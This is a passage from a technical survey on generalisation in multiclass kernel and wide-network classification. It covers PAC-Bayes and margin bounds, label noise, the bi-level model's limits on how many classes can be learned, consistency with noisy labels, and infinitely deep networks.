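With an uninformative kernel, the bound tends to 1 − 1/C as n grows, which is the error of random guessing. A useful bound needs a kernel that makes the true labels far more probable than random guessing does. To guarantee an error of at most 10%, the surprise must be at most about 0.105 per example, whatever the value of C. An uninformative kernel gives a surprise of 0.69 per example for two classes, 2.3 for ten and 6.9 for 1,000.

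The factor e is the same as in the binary case. The functions that label every training point correctly form a convex set, because each condition is a linear inequality between two scores. If the mean function ranks a wrong class b at least as high as the correct class a, then at least 1/e of the random functions rank b above a and are also wrong. Computing P is harder, because the Gaussian integral now has n(C − 1) dimensions instead of n.

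### Norm and margin bounds

Older bounds rely on yᵀK⁻¹y, the squared norm of the ridgeless fit in the kernel's function space. It is small when the labels follow the eigenvectors of K with large eigenvalues. For two classes, Harutyunyan, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Supervision Complexity and its Role in Knowledge Distillation*, bound the misclassification rate by the sum of three terms:

- a penalty for training examples whose score is on the correct side of zero by less than a chosen margin γ
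- the complexity term (2√(yᵀK⁻¹y) + 2) √(tr K) / (γn)
- a term of order 1/√n, up to a logarithm, for the chance of an unlucky training set

For C classes, the margin is the correct class's output minus the largest output among the other classes, and the complexity term gains a factor of 2C. The kernel matrix now has nC rows, which multiplies its trace by C and the complexity term by a further √C. The printed theorem omits the square root around yᵀK⁻¹y. This looks like a misprint, because without the root, multiplying the whole kernel by a constant would change the term substantially, even though it leaves ridgeless predictions unchanged. The comparison below restores the root.

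Suppose 10,000 training inputs fall into 500 tight groups. The kernel is almost 1 within a group and 0 between groups, and all the members of a group have the same label. Then P is about C⁻⁵⁰⁰, and yᵀK⁻¹y, summed over the classes, is about 500. With ζ = 0.05 and γ = 1:

| Classes | PAC-Bayes bound, random functions | Complexity term of the margin bound |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 3.5% | 0.47 |
| 10 | 11% | 30 |
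| 100 | 21% | 930 |
| 1,000 | 29% | 30,000 |

The margin bound is useless when its complexity term exceeds 1. This term grows as C^1.5, while the surprise ln(1/P) grows only as ln C. Even with two classes, adding the third term brings the margin bound to about 53%, which is worse than guessing.

On real data, norms can even be negatively correlated with the error. Wei and colleagues fitted the empirical NTK of an untrained residual network to Fashion-MNIST and found that the norm divided by √n grew with n while the error fell. Across their five settings, this measure's correlation with the true squared error was between −0.48 and −0.79. Bernstein and colleagues found that a similar norm bound, 4√(yᵀK⁻¹y/n), was nearly ten times looser than their own, which was itself uninformative.

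Mislabelled examples make the problem worse. If the two photographs 1 degree apart in the earlier example have different labels, they add about 170 to yᵀK⁻¹y, as much as 340 isolated examples. The same pair adds only ln 360 ≈ 5.9 to the surprise in the two-class PAC-Bayes bound with the NNGP, where two unrelated examples add 1.4. The pair adds two errors to the leave-one-out estimate.

### Duplicates, label noise and shifted data

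Every method in this section assumes that the training examples are drawn independently from the test distribution. Duplicates violate this assumption. The table shows what happens to a ridgeless fit (with a tiny ridge for stability) when every training example appears twice, which adds no information.

| Method | What it provides | Effect of doubling the data |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | An estimate of wrong labels and squared error | Falls to nearly zero, because the copy gives away the label |
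| Generalised cross-validation | An estimate of squared error | Falls to nearly zero |
| PAC-Bayes | A guarantee for random functions, if P is exact | Surprise per example halves |
| Norm and margin | A guarantee for the kernel classifier | Complexity term falls by 29% |

Near-duplicates, such as several photographs of one object, cause a milder version of the same effect. Holding out whole groups instead of single examples corrects this. For kernel regression, the held-out scores have a closed form, although Bachmann and colleagues write that validation on larger held-out parts has none. By the argument above, setting the coefficients of every example in a group S to zero gives the scores Y_S − (G_SS)⁻¹[GY]_S, where G_SS is the block of G for that group.

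Label noise affects the two kinds of method differently. Leave-one-out still measures how often the held-out prediction disagrees with the recorded label, but some of those labels are wrong. If a fraction ν of labels has moved to a random other class, a classifier with a true misclassification rate e has a measured rate of

e + ν − νe C/(C − 1)

With ten classes, 5% label noise and a measured error rate of 14%, the true error rate is about 9.5%. Bachmann and colleagues avoid this correction by comparing held-out scores with the clean labels. Their estimates matched the test errors almost perfectly on both datasets as they randomised more of the 20,000 training labels, but clean labels are rarely available in practice. The bounds still hold for the error against noisy labels, though noise makes them much looser.

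None of these methods can detect that future inputs will come from a different distribution. If only the class frequencies change and the new frequencies are known, weighting the leave-one-out error rate for each class by its new frequency estimates the new misclassification rate. Estimating the error under any other shift requires labelled examples from the new distribution.

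## How many classes can be learned from a given number of examples

The formulas and estimates so far apply to one training set size and one number of classes, so they do not directly show how many more examples a classifier needs as the number of classes grows. For kernel regression, there is an exact answer for simplified data with Gaussian features and eigenvalues of only two sizes. If the number of classes grows more slowly than a certain power of the number of training examples n, the misclassification rate tends to zero. If it grows faster, the predicted labels become no better than random guesses. Real neural kernels meet these assumptions only roughly, but the same two difficulties arise when classes are added, because each class has fewer examples and more incorrect classes could get the highest score.

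### Why more classes are harder

With n examples split evenly among C classes, each column of one-hot labels contains about n/C ones. Suppose that the features h₁ to h_C are independent standard normal variables, and that the correct class is the one whose feature is largest. The target of class c then has a coefficient of M/C on its own feature h_c, where M is the average value of the largest feature. M grows very slowly with C, so the coefficient falls almost as fast as 1/C. A regression on these features can learn only the linear part of the target, and the rest acts as label noise, as it does with two classes.

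| Classes | Coefficient of a target on its own feature | Share of the target's variance that is linear in the features |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.282 | 64% |
| 10 | 0.154 | 29% |
| 100 | 0.025 | 6% |

Going from two classes to C divides the survival of the signal by about C but the contamination from this noise by only about √C, because a one-hot column has a standard deviation of about 1/√C. The ratio of survival to contamination therefore falls by a factor of about √C. *Generalization for multiclass classification with overparameterized linear models* attributes the extra difficulty of multiclass problems to this difference in scaling.

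Having C times as many examples makes up for this if the features and their eigenvalues stay the same. When regression recovers only a small fraction of each feature, that fraction grows in proportion to n. With C times as many examples, the survival and the contamination both return to roughly their two-class sizes, so the relevant quantity is n/C. This rule fails once regression recovers nearly all of a feature, because the survival can't grow further.

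### The bi-level model

Muthukumar and colleagues used a model with two levels of eigenvalues to compare regression with two-class classification, and the 2022 multiclass work let the number of classes grow with n. Four exponents describe it:

- The model has n^p independent Gaussian features, with p above 1, so there are far more features than examples.
- Of these, n^r are favoured, with r below 1. Each has an eigenvalue of n^(p−q−r), while the others have eigenvalues of about 1.
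- The exponent q sets how weakly the kernel favours them. A larger q means a smaller eigenvalue.
- The number of classes C is proportional to n^t, with t below r. The correct class is the one with the largest of the first C favoured features.

The exponents p, r and q were called a, b and c in the earlier comparison of regression and classification. The classifier fits centred one-hot labels by ridgeless regression and predicts the class with the largest output. For example, if n = 10,000, p = 2, r = 0.25 and q = 1.2, there are 100 million features, and the ten favoured ones each have an eigenvalue of about 158.

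The formulas from the kernel's spectrum give the size of the signal and of the contamination. The threshold κ is again about n^(p−1), so the learnability of a favoured feature is

1/(1 + n^(q+r−1))

This tends to 1 if q + r is below 1 and to 0 if it is above 1. For a multiclass problem, the signal is the part of one class's lead over another that depends on the two classes' features. The survival is the coefficient on those features, which is roughly n^(−t) times the learnability. The contamination is the standard deviation of the rest of the lead, with one part from the other favoured features and one from the unfavoured features.

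| Source of contamination | Survival divided by contamination, up to logarithms | Ratio grows with n if |
|---|---|---|
| Other favoured features | n^((1−r−t)/2) | t < 1 − r |
| Unfavoured features | n^((p+1−2max(1, q+r)−t)/2) | t < p + 1 − 2max(1, q+r) |

Wu and Sahai (2025), in *Precise Asymptotic Generalization for Multiclass Classification with Overparameterized Linear Models*, prove that these ratios decide the outcome. Their theorem states that, as n grows,

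misclassification rate → 0 if t < min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2max(1, q + r)}

misclassification rate → 1 if t > min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2max(1, q + r)}

This settles the conjecture from 2022. An error rate of 1 matches random guessing in the limit, because guessing among C classes is wrong with probability 1 − 1/C, which tends to 1 as C grows. The proof of the second line needs t above 0. The result is different with a fixed number of classes; for two classes, the error tends to 50%.

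The condition t < 1 − r means that the number of examples must exceed the number of weights the classifier has to learn on the favoured features, which is C for each of the n^r features, or about n^(r+t) in all. Two-class problems always meet this condition because r is below 1. The other condition limits contamination from the unfavoured features, which let the classifier fit every label exactly but carry no information about the class.

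### An example with p = 2 and r = 0.25

In this case the theorem allows t up to 2.5 − 2q when q is between 0.75 and 1.25, as long as t is also below r. Regression on a linear function of the favoured features succeeds only if q is below 0.75, so it fails in every row of the following table. The table's error rates are for two classes and come from the spectrum formulas.

| q | Number of classes the theorem allows | Error, n = 10⁴ | Error, n = 10⁸ | Error, n = 10¹² |
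|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Any number up to n^0.25 | 4% | 0.4% | 0.04% |
| 1.2 | Up to about n^0.1 | 21% | 15% | 10% |
| 1.3 | Not even two | 35% | 40% | 44% |

At q = 1.2 and n = 10,000, the regression keeps only about 1.6% of each favoured feature, but this is enough to label most inputs correctly with two classes. The number of classes C can grow only as n^0.1, so learning ten times as many classes takes about ten billion times as many examples, with the number of features growing as n². At n = 10,000, the ratio of signal to contamination in a lead falls from 1.3 with two classes to 0.8 with ten.

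At q = 1.3, more data makes the classifier worse. The number of features grows as n², but the eigenvalue of the favoured features does not grow fast enough to compensate, so contamination overtakes survival.

These results fit those of Muthukumar and colleagues for two classes. When regression fails, the condition on the unfavoured features is equivalent to

q < (1 − r) + (p − 1)/2 − t/2

When t = 0, this is the two-class threshold, which is 1.25 here. With n^t classes, the threshold falls by t/2, to 1.2 for n^0.1 classes and 1.15 for n^0.2 classes. Classification therefore loses its advantage over regression gradually and keeps some of it with many classes.

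Classification can also be harder than regression. Regression succeeds if q + r < 1, but the theorem still requires t < p − 1 for classification to succeed. With p = 1.1, r = 0.5 and q = 0.1, regression on the favoured features works while classification into n^0.2 classes fails, because the one-hot labels carry so little linear signal that even slight contamination hides it.

### The proof by pairs of classes

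The two-class proofs concern the sign of one score. Wu and Sahai instead analyse the difference between the score of the correct class a and the score of each other class b.

1. Regression is linear in its targets, so the lead of a over b is what regression would give if the target were 1 for every example of class a, −1 for every example of class b and 0 for all the others.
2. At a test input, this lead equals the survival times h_a − h_b, plus a small correction because the survivals of the two features differ slightly, plus a Gaussian term with the standard deviation of the contamination.
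3. The correct class has the largest feature. Its gap to the next largest is typically of order 1/√(ln C), while the largest of the C − 1 Gaussian terms, measured in units of the contamination, is at most of order √(ln(nC)). Both change so slowly that any power growth in the ratio of survival to contamination is enough for every lead to be positive.
4. If the ratio shrinks as a power of n instead, the Gaussian terms decide the label. One rival alone would then win about half the time.
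5. With many rivals, one of them almost always wins. The Gaussian terms for different rivals have correlations of at most about one half. If the correlations were exactly one half, the terms would behave like differences between one random number and C − 1 others, and all of them would favour class a only with probability 1/C.

The survival and contamination are sums over training examples of a feature value times a label difference, weighted by the inverse of the kernel matrix. All but about 2n/C of the label differences are zero, so each sum should fluctuate by about √(n/C). The standard Hanson-Wright inequality doesn't take the zeros into account and gives a looser bound of about √n. Wu and Sahai prove a version that does.

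The multiclass proof is also complicated by the fact that a class label depends on all C features at once. A two-class proof can remove one feature from the kernel matrix so that the rest of the matrix is independent of the labels. The multiclass proof removes all C features together, then adds them back using a matrix identity. The looser 2022 proof required t < p − 2, so it did not cover any number of classes in the example with p = 2.

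### When exact fitting is worse

Class averaging, the infinite-ridge limit of ridge regression, gave better labels than least squares in the cluster model of Thrampoulidis and colleagues. Wu and Sahai find the same in the bi-level model. By their calculation, averaging succeeds if

t < min{1 − r, p + 1 − 2(q + r)}

The condition for averaging equals the condition for exact fitting when q + r is above 1, but it is looser when q + r is below 1, where regression succeeds. With p = 1.1, r = 0.5 and q = 0.1, exact fitting can learn up to about n^0.1 classes and averaging up to n^0.5. *Generalization for multiclass classification with overparameterized linear models* states the conjecture with q + r where the theorem has max(1, q + r), so for these values the conjecture matches averaging instead of exact fitting. Wu and Sahai support the averaging result with a calculation, which they expect their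 methods would turn into a proof.

The spectrum formulas explain the difference. When q + r is below 1, κ for an exact fit is far below the favoured eigenvalue, so the fit recovers nearly all of each favoured feature. Adding a ridge that raises κ to that eigenvalue halves the fraction recovered but divides the contamination from unfavoured features by about n^(1−q−r). For 10,000 examples and 50 classes with the same exponents, the formulas give a signal-to-contamination ratio of about 0.4 for the exact fit and 3.2 for averaging.

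The training labels in this model contain no mistakes, so the usual reason for avoiding an exact fit does not apply. The noise comes instead from the part of the one-hot labels that is not linear in the features. A wide network trained to convergence on squared error without a penalty corresponds to the exact fit. One trained with a strong penalty for moving away from its initial parameters, or stopped early, is closer to averaging and may support more classes from the same examples.

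### A fixed number of classes

If C stays fixed while n grows, the threshold is the same as for two classes. Wang, Muthukumar and Thrampoulidis (2021), in *Benign Overfitting in Multiclass Classification*, prove this for Gaussian features whose labels are random draws with softmax probabilities. The excess misclassification rate is at most

C² × [1/2 − arctan(ratio)/π]

where the ratio grows as a power of n if q < (1 − r) + (p − 1)/2. The bracket is the two-class formula for survival and contamination. Since labels are random here, the excess is relative to the Bayes error, the lowest rate any rule could reach. The constants in the ratio may depend on C in an unspecified way, so this bound does not show how many examples an additional class requires.

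They also study Gaussian clusters, one per class, with orthogonal means of length μ in D dimensions. Their error bound includes the term CD/(nμ²), which depends on n only through n/C. This also suggests that the number of examples per class limits the classifier.

### When support vector machines and regression agree

A multiclass support vector machine finds the smallest weights for which the correct class scores at least 1 higher than every other class on every training example. A linear model trained by cross-entropy without a penalty tends towards this solution. Ridgeless regression requires every score to equal its target. Support vector machines and ridgeless regression generally give different classifiers, but Wang and colleagues found a simple condition under which they agree.

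Let z_c be the column of centred one-hot labels for class c. If, for every class, each regression coefficient in K⁻¹z_c has the same sign as the corresponding entry of z_c, then the support vector machine gives the scores 1 − 1/C and −1/C on the training examples. It therefore chooses the same label as ridgeless regression on every new input. With two classes, the condition reduces to one that Muthukumar and colleagues found earlier.

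The condition is easy to check because the regression computes these coefficients anyway. It holds in the earlier example with six training points, where all 18 coefficients have the right sign, including those of the mislabelled point. It can fail when an example lies between others of its own class. Suppose three photographs of one class have kernel values of 1 with themselves, 0.9 between neighbours and 0.7 between the outer two, and that no other example resembles them. A fit to the outer two alone gives the middle one a score of 1.06 times its target. A support vector machine allows scores above the target, but regression has to match the target exactly, so it gives the middle photograph a negative coefficient for its own class.

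For Gaussian features with softmax labels, the condition holds with high probability if the features are numerous and none has a dominant eigenvalue. The main requirement is

(sum of eigenvalues)/(largest eigenvalue) > constant × C² n ln(Cn)

Wang and colleagues varied the number of classes C from three to six and the number of examples n from 10 to 100, using 1,000 features of equal variance. They plotted the fraction of examples whose scores matched the targets against C² n ln(Cn) divided by the number of features, and the curves for different numbers of classes overlapped. Doubling the number of classes therefore requires about four times as many features for the two methods to agree.

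In the bi-level model, the requirement becomes t < (q + r − 1)/2. For p = 2, r = 0.25 and q = 1.2, this bound is 0.225, and the classes are learnable only when t is below 0.1. The support vector machine therefore agrees with the exact fit on all these learnable problems, and cross-entropy training can learn the same number of classes. When q + r is below 1, the requirement cannot hold, and the theorem on learnable classes does not directly apply to support vector machines.

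Neural kernels do not meet the requirement on eigenvalues. For the NTK of the earlier network with one hidden layer, k(x, x) is 2 at every input of length 1, so the eigenvalues add up to 2. For perpendicular inputs, k(x, x') is 0.318. If the inputs point in random directions in many dimensions, nearly all pairs are almost perpendicular, so the constant function has an eigenvalue of at least about 0.318. The left side of the inequality is then at most 6.3, whatever the input dimension, and no useful training set is that small. The requirement is sufficient but not necessary, so the two methods may still agree. Checking the signs of the coefficients would show whether they do.

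The sign condition also holds exactly under neural collapse, an idealised description of well-trained finite networks. Late in training, the last hidden layer maps all examples of a class to nearly the same point, and the points for different classes are equally far apart. Neural collapse results from feature learning, so it is not evidence about networks in the kernel regime.

### Learning curves when n is proportional to the dimension

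The bi-level theorem is stated in powers of n and gives no error rate for a particular n. Teacher-student models can give whole learning curves. In these models, a teacher network labels random inputs and a student network learns from them. Cornacchia, Mignacco and colleagues (2022), in *Learning curves for the multi-class teacher-student perceptron*, take standard Gaussian inputs in D dimensions. Their teacher computes C linear functions with random weights and labels each input by which is largest. They let n and D grow with n/D fixed. The student corresponds to a kernel method with a linear kernel whose features all have the same eigenvalue, so it has no preferred directions.

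With more than two classes, the error depends on the joint covariance of all the student's and teacher's scores. This covariance is found by solving coupled equations for (C − 1) × (C − 1) matrices, where C is the number of classes. These equations have been solved for three classes.

| Teacher with weights of +1 or −1 | Two classes | Three classes |
|---|---|---|
| n/D above which the labels determine the teacher | 1.249 | 2.45 |
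| n/D above which the best known fast algorithm finds it | 1.493 | 2.89 |

The thresholds for three classes are slightly below twice those for two. This matches the number of unknowns, since only the C − 1 differences between the teacher's functions matter. It also agrees with the bi-level condition that the number of weights, C per favoured feature, should not exceed the number of examples. Kernel regression cannot reach these thresholds because it does not use the fact that the weights are +1 or −1.

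With Gaussian teacher weights, the error falls smoothly, with no such jump. For a fixed ridge it falls roughly as √(D/n), while the best possible error falls as D/n, so halving the error takes about four times as many examples instead of twice as many. Cornacchia and colleagues found that, for three classes, cross-entropy with a well-chosen ridge comes very close to the best possible error, but squared error stays measurably above it even at its best ridge. Simulations in 1,000 dimensions agreed closely with the theory for both losses. The agreement between cross-entropy and squared error in the bi-level model therefore depends on having far more features than examples, and may not hold when the two numbers are comparable.

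### From Gaussian features to a neural kernel

The eigenfunctions of a neural kernel are not independent Gaussian numbers. Wu and Sahai cite several mathematical results showing that models with Gaussian features can still predict the behaviour of nonlinear features if those features have enough underlying randomness. Tests by Karkada and colleagues and by Wei and colleagues support this for squared error, although the Gaussian assumption failed in some low-dimensional and nearly ridgeless cases.

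This is weaker evidence for the theorem on the number of classes than it may seem. Squared error averages over all classes, while the theorem concerns the smallest of C − 1 leads at each input. The proof uses the Gaussian distribution explicitly to show that the largest feature is clearly ahead of the next largest. Wu and Sahai think similar results are plausible for some other distributions that look the same in every direction, but they report no experiments with a neural kernel. Three assumptions of the bi-level model also seem unrealistic for neural kernels.

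The first assumption is that all the features that define the labels are equally strong. Wu and Sahai expect the conditions to become much messier without it. If one class's feature in a problem with C classes is multiplied by 0.9 before the labels are decided, that class is the correct label only about C^(−1.23) of the time, up to logarithmic factors, instead of C^(−1). With 1,000 classes, this 10% difference in strength leaves the class with only about a third as many examples as the others. Real classes also differ in how much of their signal lies in eigenfunctions with large eigenvalues. A single exponent t does not describe such a problem, and some classes can be learnable while others are not.

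The model also assumes that the unfavoured eigenvalues are equal and far outnumber the examples. Eigenvalues often fall as a power law instead. Wu and Sahai expect this to change only the effective number of features, which seems reasonable for slow decay but is not true of every power law. If the k-th eigenvalue is proportional to k^(−α) with α above 1, the spectrum formulas give an overfitting coefficient that tends to α for a ridgeless fit. The part of a score's variance that comes from label noise then stays near α − 1 times the noise variance, however large n becomes. In the bi-level model, this part vanishes relative to the noise variance as n grows, which is why an exact fit can succeed.

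The third difference is that a neural kernel has nonlinear eigenfunctions, so with enough examples it can learn some of what the linear bi-level model treats as noise. In the bi-level model, the nonlinear part of the one-hot labels remains noise however many examples there are, and with 100 classes it makes up 94% of their variance. How much the neural kernel gains at a given n depends on the eigenvalues of its nonlinear eigenfunctions and on the power that each class has in them. The exponents p, q and r have no unique values for a measured spectrum, so a prediction for a particular network should use the measured eigenvalues and class coefficients directly. The most useful check from the bi-level model is to compute the ratio of survival to contamination for each pair of classes, since a pair with a low ratio can produce many errors even when the average over all pairs is high.

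## Whether the error reaches its minimum with unlimited data

The bi-level model of the previous section adds features as n grows, whereas a real network's architecture and data distribution stay the same. The misclassification rate can't fall below the Bayes error, which is the error rate of always choosing the most probable class for each input. A method is consistent if its misclassification rate tends to the Bayes error as n grows without limit.

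Whether a wide network in the kernel regime is consistent, meaning that its error approaches the minimum as the data grows, depends mainly on label noise. With noisy labels, a network of ordinary depth needs a ridge penalty or early stopping, and the proofs cover only class probabilities that the kernel can represent. If the classes are clearly separated, fitting the training labels exactly is enough. Infinitely deep networks with unusual activation functions can be consistent even when they fit noisy labels exactly.

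In this section, the inputs have length 1 and lie on a sphere of dimension d, so each has d + 1 coordinates.

### Noisy labels with a ridge

Mistakes are most likely where the two most probable classes are almost equally probable. The earlier bound on wrong labels limited how common such inputs are by requiring that the most probable class lead the next by t or less on at most a fraction Bt^q of inputs. This is Tsybakov's noise condition with exponent q, and it has to hold only for small t. With q = 0, it places no limit on how common these inputs are. If the leads are spread evenly down to zero, q = 1, and if the lead never falls below some positive number, q can be arbitrarily large.

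*Understanding Square Loss in Training Overparametrized Neural Network Classifiers*, by Tianyang Hu, Wenjia Wang and colleagues, proves a rate for two classes. The network has one hidden layer of ReLU units without biases, and gradient descent trains the hidden weights on squared error with a penalty. If the ridge δ grows as n^(d/(2d+1)), slightly slower than √n, the misclassification rate exceeds the Bayes error by at most the order of

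n^(−s), with s = (d+1)/(2d+1) × (q+1)/(q+2)

The first factor is the rate at which the squared error of the scores falls, and the second is the exponent from the comparison of wrong labels with squared error. For d = 10, halving this bound takes about 14 times as many examples if q = 0, 7 times as many if q = 1, and 4 times as many if q is very large. No method can do better at q = 0 under the same assumptions, but at q = 1 the best possible method needs only about 5 times as many.

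Estimating the probabilities is much harder than choosing the right label. Hu and colleagues also bound the largest error in the estimated probability over all inputs, and this bound falls only as n^(−1/(4d+2)). For d = 10, halving the bound takes about four trillion times as many examples.

The theorem assumes that the class probability, as a function of the input, belongs to the kernel's function space. Hu and colleagues consider this assumption mild and say that Lipschitz functions, which change at a bounded rate, satisfy it. But a cubic class probability is Lipschitz, and this network can't learn it because the network has no biases. The result therefore shows consistency only for distributions that satisfy the assumption.

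The penalty is ordinary weight decay, which eventually drives a very wide network to the zero function. Hu and colleagues avoid this by restricting the number of training steps to a window. Training must last long enough for the initial weights to shrink until the random initial function is negligible, but it must stop before they shrink to the size of the learned changes. Such a window exists because the kernel of the hidden weights depends only on which ReLU units are active at each input, and shrinking a unit's weights does not change whether it is active.

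### Separated classes

Suppose instead that every input has only one possible label and that a gap separates the regions of the two classes. Hu and colleagues prove that the misclassification rate is then exactly zero, except with a probability of at most

b + c₁ exp(−c₂n)

where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants and b depends only on the width and can be made as small as one likes by widening the network. The ridge may be zero, so the theorem covers a network that fits its training labels exactly.

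This follows from two further assumptions, that the density of inputs is bounded away from zero within the two regions and that the norm of the trained function in the kernel's function space stays bounded as n grows. A function with a bounded norm cannot change much over a short distance, so once every possible input has a training example of its own class nearby, every score must be near its target of 1 or −1 and have the right sign. The chance that some small ball in either region contains no training example falls exponentially with n.

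The same reasoning covers C classes with one-hot labels, though Hu and colleagues do not state this extension. Near a training example of class a, the score for a stays above one half and the others stay below, so the argmax is correct.

Calling the fall in error exponential can be misleading, because it may begin only after a very large number of examples. In ten dimensions, a ball with a tenth of the data region's radius holds about 10⁻¹⁰ of the region's volume. If the argument depends on balls that small, the exponential fall begins only after about ten billion examples.

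### More than two classes

For C classes, Hu and colleagues use the simplex code, with a vector v_c for each class. They prove that the output f\*(x) with the smallest expected squared error determines every class probability:

p_c(x) = [(C − 1) f\*(x)·v_c + 1]/C

With three classes of probability 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, the inner products are 0.1, −0.05 and −0.05. A trained network's probability estimates sum to 1, but individual estimates can be negative or greater than 1. Hu and colleagues say their two-class theory generalises easily to this code, but they don't give a multiclass theorem.

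Together, the results above give a multiclass rate for noisy labels. All classes share one kernel, so if every p_c belongs to that kernel's function space, the squared error summed over the C classes falls at the two-class rate. The comparison inequality with Tsybakov's condition holds for any number of classes. The exponent s is therefore the same for C classes as for two, where q describes the lead of the most probable class over the second most probable. The constants can grow with C.

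Vigogna and colleagues prove a multiclass theorem for the case where the most probable class leads the next by at least some amount t₀ at almost every input. This hard-margin condition allows noisy labels. For example, class probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at every input satisfy it with t₀ = 0.1. Under the assumptions below, the excess misclassification rate falls exponentially with n.

1. Replace the training set by infinitely many examples and keep a positive ridge per example, δ/n. The resulting scores differ from the true probabilities, but for a small enough δ/n the difference is at most t₀/4 at every input. The most probable class then still leads by at least t₀/2, so every label is the best one.
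2. Fix δ/n at this value. The scores from n examples concentrate around those from infinitely many examples, and the chance of a deviation larger than any fixed size falls exponentially with n.
3. A label changes only if the scores deviate by a fixed multiple of the lead. So the chance of any avoidable mistake falls exponentially.

In regression, δ/n has to shrink as n grows for the bias to disappear. In classification it can stay constant, because a biased score doesn't add error if it still gives the right label. The theorem requires a kernel that can approximate the class probabilities uniformly. It doesn't cover exact fitting, where the scores may not concentrate.

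The hard-margin condition is also strict. If the class probabilities vary continuously and the data region has no gaps, the lead of the most probable class falls to zero wherever that class changes, which violates the condition. With continuous probabilities, the condition therefore requires a gap in the data along every boundary between classes, and ten classes can have up to 45 pairs that share a boundary.

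### Learning curves on image data

Between these two extremes, the error usually falls as a power of n. Cui and colleagues predict the power for two classes from two numbers. The k-th eigenvalue of the kernel falls as k^(−α), with α above 1, and r measures how smooth the true function f\* is, where r above 1/2 means that f\* lies in the kernel's function space. The labels are the signs of f\* and contain no mistakes. The misclassification rate then falls as

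n^(−αr/(1+αr)) for the maximum-margin classifier, counting r as at most 1/2

n^(−αr/(1+2αr)) for ridge classification with the best ridge, counting r as at most 1

The best δ grows as a power of n, with exponent 1 − α/(1 + 2αr). Cui and colleagues used a Gaussian kernel to estimate α and r for pairs of classes from image datasets, and the predicted powers agreed well with measured learning curves. The last two columns give the factor by which n must grow to halve the error, calculated from their exponents.

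| Task | α | r | Maximum margin | Best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 8s against 1s | 1.65 | 0.39 | 6 | 12 |
| Fashion-MNIST, T-shirts against coats | 1.72 | 0.23 | 12 | 23 |
| CIFAR-10, animals against vehicles | 1.005 | 0.07 | 31,000 | 60,000 |

The factors in the CIFAR-10 row are rough because they are extrapolated from about 10,000 images, but they suggest that consistency is of little practical use for this kernel on these photographs.

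Cui and colleagues also find that if the ridge δ falls faster than n^(1−α), the error levels off at a positive value, even though no label is wrong. With α = 2 and no ridge, the earlier formula for the correlation between the true and learned scores gives a final error of 21%. The nonlinear part of sign(f\*) again causes this by acting as noise.

This plateau depends on treating the eigenfunctions as independent Gaussian variables. Given enough data, a real kernel with a complete set of eigenfunctions can learn this part too, but truly random labels remain a problem.

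### What exact fitting of noisy labels costs

Suppose there are two classes and each label is wrong with probability ν, whatever the input, so the Bayes error is ν. Without a ridge, the average score tends to 1 − 2ν times the correct sign as n grows. As noted in the previous section, the score also keeps a random part, whose variance is α − 1 times the label noise variance of 4ν(1 − ν).

Hu and colleagues give the eigenvalues of their network's kernel as falling like k^(−(d+1)/d), so α − 1 is 1/d. They also note that deeper networks correspond to the Laplace kernel, whose eigenvalues fall at the same rate. If the random part is Gaussian, the misclassification rate tends to

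ν + (1 − 2ν) Φ(−(1 − 2ν)√d / √(4ν(1 − ν)))

| Bayes error | Exact fit, d = 2 | Exact fit, d = 10 | Exact fit, d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 12.4% | 10.0% | 10.0% |
| 20% | 28.7% | 20.5% | 20.0% |
| 30% | 40.7% | 33.4% | 30.0% |
| 40% | 47.7% | 45.2% | 40.4% |

An exact fit is therefore never quite consistent at a fixed dimension, but in high dimensions the excess error is small unless the labels are close to random. The d = 2 column may understate the excess error, because Cheng and colleagues found that the variance of a ridgeless NTK fit kept growing with n on two-dimensional data. *Wide and deep neural networks achieve consistency for classification* (Radhakrishnan, Belkin and Uhler, 2023) cites a proof by Beaglehole, Belkin and Pandit that finite-depth NTKs fitted without a ridge are not consistent for every distribution.

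With more classes, the most probable class more often has only a small lead over the others. Suppose that three classes have probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 at every input and that d = 10. The exact fit then picks the most probable class at only about half of the inputs, according to the covariance formula for class scores. Its misclassification rate is 65%, compared with a Bayes error of 60% and 67% for random guessing.

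A ridge removes this extra error as n grows by limiting how many eigenfunctions the regression learns. With the ridge that Hu and colleagues use, that number grows roughly as n^(d/(2d+1)). For d = 10 and n = 10,000, it is about 80, and the scores keep only around 1% of the noise variance. That share tends to zero as n grows, while the exact fit for d = 10 keeps 10% at any n.

Early stopping works in much the same way. *Towards a Statistical Understanding of Neural Networks* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) reviews a result by Lai and colleagues that, at any stopping time, the test error of a very wide ReLU network with one hidden layer is close to that of kernel regression stopped at the same time. Training on the average loss for a time t gives the same rates as ridge regression with δ = n/t, except that ridge regression can't take full advantage of very smooth targets.

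For d = 10, the right stopping time grows as n^0.52, so 100 times as many examples require about 11 times as much training time. A network of any width that trains until it fits every noisy label has trained for too long. The same is true in the multiclass case, since one stopping time applies to every class score.

### Infinitely many layers

Radhakrishnan and colleagues study networks that are infinitely deep as well as infinitely wide, without a ridge. The networks are fully connected and have no biases, and all inputs have non-negative coordinates. They scale the activation function φ so that φ² has mean 1 for a standard Gaussian input.

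The kernel recursion then reduces to repeating one function. If two inputs have inner product z, their NNGP similarity after one layer is g(z) = E[φ(u)φ(v)], where u and v are standard Gaussians with correlation z. After L layers it is g applied L times. An input's similarity to itself stays at 1. What happens to every other pair depends mainly on g near zero, where

g(0) = (mean of φ)² and g′(0) = (mean of φ′)²

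and both means are over a standard Gaussian input. Radhakrishnan and colleagues show that the labels tend to one of three well-known classifiers.

| Mean of φ | Mean of φ′ | Label in the limit | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not 0 | Any | Majority vote: the most common label in the training set | ReLU, sigmoid |
| 0 | 0 | The label of the nearest training example | (x² − 1)/√2 |
| 0 | Not 0 | A vote of all examples, weighted by a singular kernel | tanh, sine, some cubic polynomials |

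If the mean of φ is not zero, all pairs of different inputs become equally similar, so the kernel no longer shows which training examples are close. For ReLU, the off-diagonal NTK tends to one quarter of the diagonal value. The earlier table for two vectors at 60 degrees shows this ratio starting to fall. Radhakrishnan and colleagues have not proved that every function in this row leads to the majority vote, but they know of no exception.

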